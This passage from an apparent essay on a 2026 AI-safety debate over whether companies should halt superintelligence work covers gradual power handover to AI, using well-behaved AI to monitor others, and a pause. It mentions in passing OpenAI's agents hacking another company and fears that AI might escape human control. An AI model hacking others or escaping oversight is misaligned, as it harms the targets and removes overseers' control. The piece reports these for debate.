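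Even so, he thought Amodei had not solved the problem. If an AI makes decisions better and much faster than any person, companies and governments that rely on it may outperform those that don't, and each could hand over a little more power without anyone planning the overall outcome. Calling for "democratic control" does not explain how voters would keep up. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested using well-behaved AI to monitor other systems and keep badly behaved ones too weak to endanger the world. That would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has a better plan.

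His conclusion strengthens the case for a global pause more than the case for one company stopping alone, because Anthropic's rivals have no better answer. But it does reduce the value of Plan C. Elon Musk has said that under superintelligence people will be "like pet Labradors". That would count as survival in the formula, but many people would not think it worth a large gamble.

### Whether there is a consensus for stopping

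Alexander wrote that rationalist and EA circles had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying that even a weak version was a minority view and the full version was rare. Neither had survey evidence. Most respondents to Denkenberger's small 2025 poll thought it acceptable to work at AI companies, which contradicts the second part of SURA, but Coxon's resignation could have changed their minds since.

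LessWrong readers gave Irving's post a score of 438 and Grace's 398, so people who want to slow AI down had support there. But Irving would let a company resume training, and Grace wrote about regulation and the public, so a reader could vote for both and still want alignment researchers to stay in their jobs.

Opinion seems to have become stricter in 2026. In March, Alexander wrote a dialogue in which the typical supporter of a pause rejected stopping alone, but by November respected researchers were defending the idea. A purity spiral could have caused this change, but so could the events of those months, when Anthropic weakened its promise to hold back, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and Christiano came to think that AI might escape human control within a year.

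Some campaigners treat working at an AI company as a test of sincerity. In her June interview with Shapira, Elmore said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She also accused Mowshowitz of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the people meant to restrain it. Five months later, Mowshowitz was defending calls for companies to stop. Evidently, people can sympathize with SURA without being allies, and Elmore's standard is much stricter than Mowshowitz's.

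The handoverism dispute fits the idea of a purity spiral poorly. Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from rival executives, who gain no standing among safety campaigners by demanding stricter commitment. In a purity spiral, people also tend to accept a charge against an opponent, or keep quiet if they doubt it. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to stop building superintelligence, but he checked the accusation and rejected it.

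Alexander's critics attacked his position harshly but mostly treated him with respect. Buterin praised his earlier work at length. Pace found the argument deeply distasteful, but said he did not want to win through the number of replies and that Alexander had no duty to answer him. Alexander kept writing and conceded little, but he has a large readership and does not need a job from any of his critics. A junior researcher who agreed with him might see the response and stay quiet.
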